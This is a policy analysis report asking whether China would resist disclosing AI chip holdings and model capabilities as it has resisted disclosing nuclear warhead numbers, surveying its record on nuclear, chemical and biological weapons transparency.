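# Would China Resist Disclosing AI Compute and Capabilities as It Resisted Nuclear Transparency?

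## The comparison between warhead counts and AI disclosure

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and for decades its government has declined to say how many warheads it has. The published figures are outside estimates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as reported by SpaceWar, estimated that China had 500 warheads in 2024, compared with 3,708 for the United States and 4,380 for Russia, excluding retired warheads. Chinese writers have defended the secrecy as a way for a weaker power to protect itself.

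If the United States asked China to disclose how many advanced AI chips it has, which models it is training and what those models can do, China might resist, as it did when asked about its nuclear warheads.

This is still a supposition, because US officials have publicly asked for something vaguer. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. The proposal was an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security. By November, Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange their practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*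 (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither request involves counting chips. But if the two governments ever wanted to limit AI development, they would have trouble writing the limit without numbers, so a request for chip counts is worth thinking through before anyone makes it.

### What Washington would be asking for

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called compute, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in numbers of chips. A country's or company's chip holdings are the number, type and location of the advanced AI chips it owns or rents. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through offshore partners. An accurate count of China's chip holdings would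 therefore have to include chips in other countries.

A training run is the single large computation that produces a model. A description of one gives its compute, duration, hardware and data. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which anyone who holds them can copy and run elsewhere. Evaluation results are measurements of what the finished model can do, including dangerous things such as hacking or helping someone build a weapon. US and Chinese officials grew more worried about such abilities after the US company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

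Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and test them whatever the developer says about them. Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent, because no government gives foreigners its warheads to test.

US export controls, which restrict the sale or rental of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, are the main reason a chip count is sensitive. Experts told the news agency AFP that the latest tightening is cutting Chinese access to chips in the short term and giving Beijing more reason to develop its own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

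Much of what outsiders know about Chinese thinking on these matters comes from unofficial talks. Track II dialogues bring together non-officials, such as scholars and retired officers, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials attending in a private capacity. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, cite a count of eight such US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, two of them specifically about the safety and governance of the most advanced models. One Track II dialogue on AI and national security has gone on for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva*. Some of the discussion is quite specific. In September 2026, members of a US–China dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had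 attacked, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported. But agreements reached in these talks don't bind governments, and Camp and Bachman add that most participants come from foreign policy or the military, with few engineers among them. The shortage of engineers is a drawback when discussing what a list of chips would reveal.

### McGuire's parallel

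In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that China's behaviour in AI talks is "consistent with, and informed by" its long refusal to agree to substantive arms control with the United States. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control.

McGuire's first reason is that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet decline. His second is that China never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow had negotiated without result until that crisis, and nine months after it they had signed both a hotline agreement and a partial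 ban on nuclear tests. His third is the only official AI dialogue between the United States and China under Biden, held in May 2024. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Camp and Bachman list China's science and industry ministries in the delegation too. McGuire expects Beijing to treat any agreement limiting its AI capabilities as arms control.

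McGuire advocates tighter export controls, and the parallel helps his case, but that is no reason to dismiss it. A more serious problem is that he writes about limits on what China may build, while this report asks what China would disclose. A government could refuse such limits and still agree to disclosure.

In the nuclear case, though, China has resisted both. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, distinguishes arms control that caps capabilities from measures that only build confidence, such as transparency and advance notice of missile launches. Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that China has been persistently reluctant even about confidence-building. The AI arrangements now under discussion belong with these milder measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them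 as voluntary and non-binding, without enforcement or verification. McGuire's parallel therefore seems to extend to disclosure, though it may not hold there.

### The argument in four premises

One reason to expect China to resist AI disclosure as it resisted nuclear transparency is that the weaker side, meaning the party with less of the capability in question, may lose more when both sides disclose.

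1. China withheld its warhead numbers because it was the weaker side.
2. China is the weaker side in AI.
3. Disclosure about AI would expose that weakness in a way that the United States could exploit.
4. Beijing sees it so.

Therefore China will resist disclosure about AI.

Any of the four premises could be false. One is that weakness explains China's nuclear secrecy. Wu supports it, calling China "the weaker party in an asymmetric nuclear relationship" that put building a force able to retaliate ahead of reassuring anyone. But Wu also describes the nuclear superpowers finishing their own testing and then writing treaties to stop everyone else's. If the secrecy came mainly from distrust of other people's rules, or from bureaucratic habit, then the premise is wrong and the secrecy should outlast the weakness. By the estimates Wu uses, the Chinese stockpile grew from around 260 warheads in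 2015 to 600 in 2025, and in May 2026 Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still described a Chinese refusal to discuss numbers. This limited evidence fits the habit theory, but it also fits the weakness theory, since 600 is still a small fraction of the US stockpile.

The premise that China is weak in AI would be false if China had caught up, but it would also fail if "AI" were too broad a category to be weak in. McGuire puts Chinese models only eight months behind American ones, yet expects China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year. If so, China has a lot to hide about its chips and perhaps rather little about its models. The premise therefore has to be assessed separately for each kind of disclosure, and the argument may well hold for one and fail for another.

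The premise about exposure is that disclosure would reveal something new and that Washington could act on it. Some Americans openly hope for this. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talks let Washington see China's AI "vulnerabilities" and how to exploit them. Chu meant this as a reason for Americans to keep talking, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it a reason to say as little as possible.

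McGuire lists four ways Chinese firms get US computing power despite export controls: they buy chips that the rules still allow, rent them through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with US chipmaking technology. A declaration of every chip's type and location would show how much computing power came by each route, and Washington could then close the most used one. The declaration would not harm China in this way if US agencies already knew all this, or if it were too coarse to act on. A single national total, for example, would be of very little use to an export control officer.

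Beijing's own view is the hardest part to establish, and the evidence is mixed. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept a mutual exchange on incident reporting and model evaluation methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, quotes Cai but cautions that such experts do not speak for the government. Cai objects to the United States setting the terms much more than to exposure. But Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best models in July 2026, partly on national security grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

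McGuire also notes that Chinese leaders and companies have repeatedly called US export controls the biggest constraint on China's AI, which is odd if the government is determined to hide its weakness. China seems willing to admit that it is short of chips, but it has reason to hide how large the shortage is and how it copes. The premise would be false outright if Chinese officials came to see disclosure as useful, for instance because declaring a large number impressed customers or rivals.

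Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if Washington offers China nothing that would outweigh the disadvantages of disclosure. China could also resist for reasons outside the argument, such as ordinary commercial secrecy, so a refusal would not by itself show that the nuclear comparison was right.

### Five levels of disclosure

"Resist" can mean anything from silence to hard bargaining, so the prediction that China would resist disclosure is too vague to disprove. A five-level scale, from no disclosure to disclosure that the other side can verify for itself, makes the prediction testable.

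1. Refusal. In 2024 China declined a follow-on to the nuclear talks of November 2023, as Hammer (2024) reported in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*. Even the 2023 meeting had produced little: a senior US official complained of having learned nothing new, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. The AI equivalent would be a flat refusal to discuss chip holdings. The nearest thing so far is China's decision not to sign a US-drafted declaration on military AI in 2023, which Camp and Bachman describe, though that text asked for principles and not for data.

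2. Statements of policy only. China regularly repeats its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, as Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* records. In AI, the Chinese summary of the September 2026 summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as Lonergan reports. This is transparency of intentions, meaning openness about policy and purpose. The three levels that follow involve transparency of capabilities, meaning openness about numbers, locations and performance.

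3. Selective voluntary disclosure. China drove its new DF-61 intercontinental missiles through Beijing in the parade of September 2025, for everyone to photograph. In 2026 the Chinese company Huawei did something similar at the AI conference, where it showed a computing system of 8,192 chips, according to Asia Society. An open-weight release also belongs here. The owner picks what to show and when, and the audience learns nothing about the rest.

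4. Reciprocal declarations. Each side gives the other the same kind of information. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their missile systems, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* recalls. The AI example is the channel for reporting serious incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. It covers events, however, and a matching exchange of chip totals does not exist.

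5. Verified declarations. Verification means checking a declaration by means that do not depend on trusting the party that made it. New START, the US–Russian treaty that capped warheads from 2011 until early 2026, provided for regular inspections, although Russia had stopped allowing them well before the end, as an opinion piece in The Hill points out. AI has only proposals at this level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce such agreements. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual type of AI chip.)

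China is more open about some aspects of its nuclear forces than others. It states its policy intentions and displays selected missiles at parades, but refuses to disclose the size of its arsenal. If it treated AI the same way, it would make declarations about human control and show an impressive machine at a conference, but would not disclose how many chips there are or where they are.

Few governments would give a rival a list of their most valuable hardware and get nothing back, so we would learn almost nothing from China's refusal of a one-way request. In this report, China resists a disclosure if the United States offers the same information in return and China still refuses or offers only statements of policy. Selective disclosure counts as partial resistance. If China declared its chip holdings in exchange for a U.S. declaration, even without verification, that would depart from its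 practice on nuclear weapons.

The scale is harder to apply to AI than to warheads. The Chinese government owns all of the country's warheads and only it can declare them, whereas companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance train AI models and make their own announcements. A company may publish a figure that the government would have preferred to keep quiet, so its disclosure doesn't prove that the government has agreed to anything.

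## What China has disclosed and withheld about its weapons

In November 2025, the Chinese government explained its view of nuclear transparency in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. The government says transparency should help states trust one another, and that each state should practise it voluntarily, according to its own conditions and security environment. It says openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value at present, and cites its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example.

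This doctrine lets each state set its own standard of transparency, so China can decline to give a warhead total and still call itself transparent. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted a report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits them to work towards disarmament. In the report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the ministry claimed that China practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security" and warned that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) worked from the Chinese text of the white paper and concluded that Beijing does not accept calls for more openness about its nuclear capabilities or the location of its forces.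 The passage is hard to read any other way.

### The missing numbers

In October 2020 the Russian newspaper Kommersant asked Fu Cong, who then ran the foreign ministry's arms control department, about an American claim that China might already have 1,000 warheads. Fu replied that the Pentagon's latest report put the figure in the low 200s, but he declined to confirm any number. The ministry published the transcript as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). Fu called China the most transparent of the nuclear-weapon states about doctrine, but said it needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about numbers to keep its deterrent effective. When the interviewer asked whether China had the third-largest arsenal, Fu said he did not know whether it was ahead of France and Britain.

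The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March that China had more than 600. These estimates are close but not fully independent, because SIPRI draws partly on US government sources.

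Estimates of the future are much less reliable. The US Defense Department expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). To get there from 620, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year. SIPRI's estimate rose by 100 during 2024 but by only 20 during 2025. China may have slowed down, or the earlier estimate may have been too high.

China has not published its plans for its nuclear forces. It says only that it keeps them at the minimum level that national security requires, without saying what that level is. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reports that in 2021 outside observers found hundreds of new missile silos in three fields, at Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Satellites can count silos but are less useful for telling which ones hold missiles. Lewis estimates that China has deployed about 492 long-range missiles and heavy bombers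 and would have about 642 if every launcher were loaded, but it is unclear whether the additional 150 missiles exist.

China also withholds the size of its military stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in warheads. These stocks limit how many warheads it can build. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor estimates them at 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

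China used to report its civilian plutonium, however. In 1997 China and eight other states, including the United States, Russia and Japan, told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they would follow common guidelines under which each state publishes its civilian plutonium holdings every year, as the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* records. China declared 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2012, the same as in the two years before, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's 2012 civilian plutonium declaration* (2013). That was less than 0.5 percent of its estimated military stock.

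The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) lists China's plutonium holdings at the end of 2016. China has not reported its holdings since 2017, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation. Japan, by contrast, filed its figures again in August 2025.

The timing is suspicious because, according to the foundation, China began enlarging its capacity to produce plutonium shortly before the reports stopped. The foundation calculates that civilian facilities could supply enough for roughly 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if China ignored the political risks of using them that way. China thus published the figure while it was trivial and stopped around the time it might have become revealing. This is the clearest case of China withdrawing a figure it had once given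 regularly, though the timing doesn't prove that military secrecy was the motive.

### Talks about nuclear weapons

In the 2020 interview, Fu also rejected the three-way arms control negotiations that President Trump wanted with China and Russia. He called the proposal a trick to let the United States leave New START. He said China would be happy to join if the United States first cut its arsenal to a level comparable with China's, which he did not expect to see in his lifetime. He was willing to hold bilateral talks on missile defence, strategic stability and ways to reduce nuclear risks, but apparently not to give figures for China's arsenal.

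China and the United States held nuclear talks in November 2023. The following July, China's foreign ministry announced that it would "hold off" on another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan, as Liang (2024) reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. Since the November talks, the United States had approved four arms packages for Taiwan worth just over $1 billion in total, though such approvals don't always lead to deliveries. The ministry asked Washington to respect China's "core interests" before talks could resume.

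The ministry suspended the talks to put pressure on Washington over Taiwan, and did not object to any question the Americans had asked about warheads. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of secrecy than it first appears. A future exchange of AI data could break down for a similar reason, even if neither government objected to sharing the data.

New START expired in February 2026, and US officials said any new agreement would have to include China (Cook, 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*). In its April report, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that asking China to join three-way disarmament negotiations at this stage was not "fair, reasonable, or realistic". It also urged Washington to respond positively to Russia's proposal, which Lewis describes as an offer to keep to the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. So China favoured numerical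 limits for the two larger arsenals while refusing to discuss its own numbers.

In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lewis points out that most of the declaration repeats what the five recognised nuclear powers said in January 2022, and that only the dialogue is new.

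Lewis would ask each leader to pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Nobody would need to send inspectors, and each country would only have to declare which of its systems count toward the limit. China would give up very little secrecy by making that declaration. But if every Chinese launcher were loaded, China would be only about 58 below the limit, so Beijing might reject the pledge because of the cap, without objecting strongly to the declaration.

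### Reports, launch notices and monitoring stations

According to the white paper, China had filed six national reports on its nuclear forces under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it filed another in April 2026. That report gives no number of warheads, although the five recognised nuclear powers agreed on common headings in 2013 that make their reports look equivalent. Its section on nuclear weapons covers who can order their use, says that the forces keep a "moderate level of alert" in normal times, and names abilities that the military is improving, such as early warning. China is more open about its military spending, which it has reported to the United Nations every year since 2007.

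China is somewhat more forthcoming about missile tests. A test launch can look like the start of an attack, so advance warning reduces the chance of a panicked response. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. China notifies other countries when it chooses to, as it did before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

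In July 2026 China fired another missile into the Pacific, this time from a submarine, and the Chinese and US governments described the advance warning differently. In Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said the warning demonstrated the armed forces' openness and transparency. The US State Department complained that it came only hours before the launch and lacked key details, according to Frontado's *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because no agreement specified what the notice had to contain and China, which gave it voluntarily, could decide for itself what was enough. The Chinese navy announced the minute of launch and said the missile carried a dummy warhead. Kristensen and colleagues identified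 the missile as probably a JL-2, an older type, flying its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres for the first time.

China's agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches counts against the idea that a weaker country always avoids reciprocal disclosure, since the US military estimates that Russia has more than seven times as many warheads as China. But a launch notice reveals little, because other countries' satellites and radars may well detect the missile anyway. Like a report through the new channel for AI incidents, a notice covers a single event, and it doesn't disclose how many missiles the country has left.

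China has gone further under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of stations to detect them. China agreed to build 11 of these stations and a laboratory. The foreign ministry says that six stations had been certified by August 2025 and that work on certifying two more began that October. Fu said in 2020 that China was already sending data to the network in real time. This gives outsiders a way to check China's promise not to test. When the United States accused China of secret low-yield tests in early 2026, China denied it, and the organisation that runs the network could not substantiate the charge, according to Chatham House. However, very small explosions are hard to detect, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. China signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, which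 Fu blamed on American talk of resuming tests.

### Why chemical plants are different

China has let international inspectors into its chemical industry hundreds of times. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks that members comply. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. The total averages about one inspection every two weeks since the convention took effect in 1997. According to the white paper, China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member. These are the government's figures, but the inspectors also keep records and could easily contradict an invented total.

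A general Chinese dislike of foreign inspectors does not easily explain nuclear secrecy, because China accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike an American request for warhead numbers, the convention places the same duties on the United States and nearly every other country, and its inspectors work for an international body. No member may keep an arsenal, so declarations do not show one country to be far behind another. A long list of chemical plants shows that China has a large chemical industry, which is not a weakness that Washington could exploit.

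China also benefits from the convention, which obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. On this subject Beijing is the one asking for disclosure, and it complains in the white paper that Japan has still not given "comprehensive, detailed and accurate information" about where the weapons are.

These differences occur together, so the chemical case can't show which of them matters most. Other agreements help a little. China has filed yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1988, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That convention also bans a whole class of weapons and applies equally to its members, but it has no inspectors. China says it would like a binding protocol to add verification. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019)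 recounts that China accepted the importance of on-site inspections in the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, even though the subject was nuclear. China objected mostly to the advantage of the few countries, including the United States, that have advanced intelligence systems of their own.

Gallagher reports a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an integral part of an arms control treaty, but warns that they may reject the same measure if someone proposes it separately as "transparency". The foreign ministry wrote similarly in April 2026 that verification measures "should not be developed away from the specific treaties". An equal, binding treaty therefore seems important for getting China to accept verification, perhaps more important than how intrusive the inspections are. But it isn't sufficient, because no treaty has yet led China to disclose how many warheads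 it has.

### The record on the five levels

| Subject | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Warhead total | 1, refusal |
| Military plutonium and enriched uranium | 1, refusal |
| Civilian plutonium | 4, reciprocal declarations, until 2017; none since |
| Planned size of the arsenal | 2, policy only ("minimum level") |
| National reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2, policy only, though in a shared format |
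| Shenzhen promise of a dialogue | 2, policy only |
| Missile parades | 3, selective |
| Notices of the 2024 and 2026 missile tests | 3, selective |
| Military spending reports to the UN | 3, selective |
| Launch notices exchanged with Russia | 4, reciprocal |
| Biological weapons declarations | 4, reciprocal |
| Nuclear test monitoring | 5, verified, but without on-site inspections so far |
| Chemical industry | 5, verified |

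How much China discloses depends heavily on the subject. It accepts level 5 of the scale for chemical plants but won't go as far as level 3 for warheads, where a single rounded total, given voluntarily, would be enough. None of the entries at levels 4 and 5 requires China to reveal the size of its nuclear arsenal. The civilian plutonium reports came closest to doing so, and China has stopped filing them.

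### Whether openness grew with the arsenal

If China hides its numbers because its arsenal is small and vulnerable, it should become more open as the arsenal grows. In an article that Rust summarises, Wu suggested that China might be entering a "new era" in which it would be confident enough in its forces to engage on reducing nuclear risks. Rust thinks the white paper may be a sign of the same change. The stockpile has more than doubled since 2015, so there has been time for some increase in openness to appear.

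China has disclosed some information about its weapons. Its test-ban stations were certified from December 2016 onwards, and it gave notice of the two Pacific tests. According to Cheng, the parade of September 2025 was the first time China displayed nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air together. Mokry (2025) found in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that Chinese commentators describe the country's openness as unprecedented, citing the launch notices and the closure of old weapons facilities.

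But a parade leaves the size of the arsenal open to argument, as Kommersant's interviewer pointed out to Fu in 2020. Marshall Billingslea, the US arms control envoy, had compared the parades of 2009 and 2019, claimed that the display had grown about tenfold, and took this as a sign that the arsenal was expanding rapidly. Fu answered that China, like every other nuclear power, was modernising its forces. He gave no figure, though one could have refuted any exaggeration. A government that states a number also risks being shown by later evidence to have given a false one, which it avoids by only displaying weapons at a parade.

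China has become less open about quantities over the decade, because its plutonium reports ended and nothing replaced them. Its position on disclosing warhead numbers has hardly changed. Fu refused to give a total when the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads, and Beijing still refused in 2026, when its arsenal was about three times that size. Mokry compared the arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and found the same nuclear principles in all three. She expects China to keep combining limited openness about operations with strict secrecy about capabilities.

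This is only modest evidence against the idea that China would become more open as it grew stronger, because its arsenal is still much smaller than the American one. Publishing a total would not necessarily reassure anyone either. Rust argues that if China gave up its secrecy, it might be moving away from a purely defensive nuclear posture.

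## Why China keeps its warhead numbers secret

The most obvious reason for China to hide the size of its arsenal is that a small nuclear force is safer when an enemy doesn't know how many weapons there are or where to find them. If this is the only reason, weakness explains the secrecy and the first premise of the argument about AI is true. But Chinese and foreign writers have also suggested that openness favours strong countries in general, that arms control freezes the leader's advantage, that Chinese leaders refuse to share information with a government they distrust, or that officials classify everything about the military out of habit. Several of these reasons could be true at once, and each would lead China to guard different facts about AI.

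### Surviving a first strike

According to Wu, China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after the United States had made nuclear threats during the Korean War. Once China had a few weapons, the risk was that a stronger enemy would destroy them all before China could fire any.

A country in this position can still deter an attack if its enemy doubts that it could destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons. This doubt is called first-strike uncertainty. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) measures it as the probability that a country that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. If some weapons would survive even a surprise attack, the country has what strategists call assured retaliation.

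Wu lists four ways a country can ensure that it is able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. It can build a very large number of weapons, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea at all times, keep missiles in silos ready to launch as soon as sensors detect an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, it stored most warheads away from their missiles in peacetime, and its mobile missiles normally stayed in garrison. It therefore depended on hiding its weapons. Crews kept missiles in tunnels, and crews on the road stopped and camouflaged their launchers when a foreign satellite was due overhead.

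A hypothetical example shows how much secrecy can help deter an attacker. Suppose an attacker knows where 20 Chinese missiles are and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. Now suppose the attacker also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has more missiles hidden somewhere, which the attack would miss. The attacker escapes retaliation only if it destroys all 20 and no others exist, and the chance of both is 0.82 × 0.5, or 41 percent. The attacker's estimated risk of retaliation has risen from 18 to 59 percent. China gets this benefit even if it has no hidden missiles, as long as the attacker can't rule them out.

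If China declared the location of every missile, it would lose this protection. If it had 20 missiles, the attacker's risk of retaliation would fall back to 18 percent. If it also had five hidden missiles, declaring them would give the attacker 25 known targets and a 22 percent risk, whereas keeping those five hidden would have made retaliation certain.

Declaring only the total gives away less. If China announced 25 missiles and the attacker had found only 20, the attacker would learn that five were missing but not where they were. It would then have more reason to hold back. Announcing exactly 20 would hurt China, because the attacker would learn that it had found them all. A range, such as "between 20 and 30", would preserve most of the attacker's doubt.

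Wu reached a similar conclusion about the real arsenal in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). He thought that disclosing the exact number of weapons and where China stores and deploys them would help an enemy plan a disarming strike. So would precise details of missile guidance, which an enemy could use to design countermeasures. But he thought disclosing a rough total, which he put at no more than 300, would do no damage and might even help. If he is right, first-strike uncertainty is a good reason for China to hide where its weapons are, but a rather poor reason to withhold even a rough total.

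### What secrecy hid in the 1970s

China's early missile force is the best evidence that secrecy protected a weak country. According to Wu, China had deployed only about 25 DF-3 missiles by the mid-1970s, and each needed a convoy of service trucks and about four hours to prepare for launch. Yet American and Soviet leaders concluded that they couldn't destroy every missile in a first strike and that China could retaliate.

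Chinese leaders did not share this confidence until the mid-1980s, with good reason. The missile force first launched a missile without outside technical support in March 1977. Until about 1980, it also could not operate its missiles for half of each year, after the experienced soldiers left the service. Its officers called this the "hibernation period." Foreign intelligence agencies could find evidence that China had deployed a missile but not that the crew could fire it, so they assumed the crew could.

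For roughly ten years, foreigners believed in a Chinese deterrent that China's own leaders doubted. Truthfully disclosing how ready the force was in 1975 would have weakened that deterrent far more than disclosing its missile types.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to assess China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured, even though China's missile force officially entered combat duty in 1984. Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence, since its leaders felt secure with a force that might well have failed to strike back.

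That conclusion goes a little beyond the model. Nobody attacked China in those years, but perhaps nobody had much reason to, in which case the deterrent was never really tested. Wu also reports that the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the United States could disarm China and use this ability to coerce it. He answers that they assume perfect American intelligence. Their disagreement is over how much Chinese concealment hides, and an outsider can't easily settle that.

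Other scholars doubt that China was ever content with uncertainty. An article summary from Harvard's Belfer Center describes China's strategy as assured retaliation. It finds only "limited ambiguity", which concerns whether China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would still apply after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. If this reading is right, secrecy about numbers was a temporary substitute for a stronger force, and China should need it less as its force improves.

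Chinese fears of an American first strike have some basis in American debate. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should preserve its ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force, and quoted Chinese experts who distrusted Washington because it would not say whether it accepted being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. A decade later, Jiang (2026) writes in *What is nuclear order?* that China has traditionally kept its arsenal small and its transparency low "to bolster its deterrence", and that the United States has refused to promise not to attack the weapons China would retaliate with.

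### Openness as an advantage of the strong

Some Chinese writers make a broader argument that applies to any military capability. In *Strategic Transparency*, a 2012 essay in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Teng Jianqun of the China Institute of International Studies complained that Western countries judge China's openness by Western standards. Teng argued that a strong country frightens its rivals by displaying its forces, while a weak country that does so reveals its vulnerabilities, so it is unfair to ask both for the same information.

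Teng illustrates this with a story from the classic Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang, the prime minister of a small kingdom, has only an empty fortress against a formidable enemy, so he tricks the enemy into believing it is full of traps and ambushes. The story fits the missile force of the 1970s better than Teng may have intended. The trick also works only if the enemy can't see inside, which was a safer assumption before commercial satellites.

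A weak point in the essay is that Teng says making the arsenal known would "undoubtedly invalidate" the deterrent, but also says the number and deployment of Chinese weapons matter little, given the pledge never to use them first. These claims are consistent only if the number matters little to people who trust the pledge and a great deal to anyone planning an attack. The Americans who ask for the number generally don't trust the pledge.

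Britain and France are a more serious difficulty. Their arsenals are also tiny compared with the American one, yet as Wu points out in the Li and Zhao volume, they can publish how many nuclear missiles they have, because each keeps a quiet submarine on patrol that an enemy can't find. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than whether it would survive. (The British government has since become less open: in 2021 it stopped publishing the number of operational warheads, although it still states a ceiling.)

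If Teng is right, China should become more open as it grows stronger. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* reports signs of this. The Chinese textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* treats a display of strength, such as a large military parade, as a form of deterrence. But most governments would like to show off their strengths and hide their weaknesses. As China grows stronger, it is therefore likely to change what it displays long before it is willing to publish a complete inventory.

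### Fear of freezing a lead

Chinese distrust of arms control owes much to the history of nuclear testing. In 1963, a year before China's first test, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty that restricted testing. Wu describes this as an attempt to stop China from developing nuclear weapons. By the time China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, the United States had carried out about 1,050 tests and China 45.

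The ban stopped both countries from testing, but the Americans already had far more experience. Engineers learn from tests whether a warhead is reliable and whether a new design works. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) infers from China's small number of tests that it has only a few tested designs it could certify for deployment. Wu argues that the treaty kept the Chinese programme at a low technical level. China evidently expected this, since it tested more often during the three years of negotiation.

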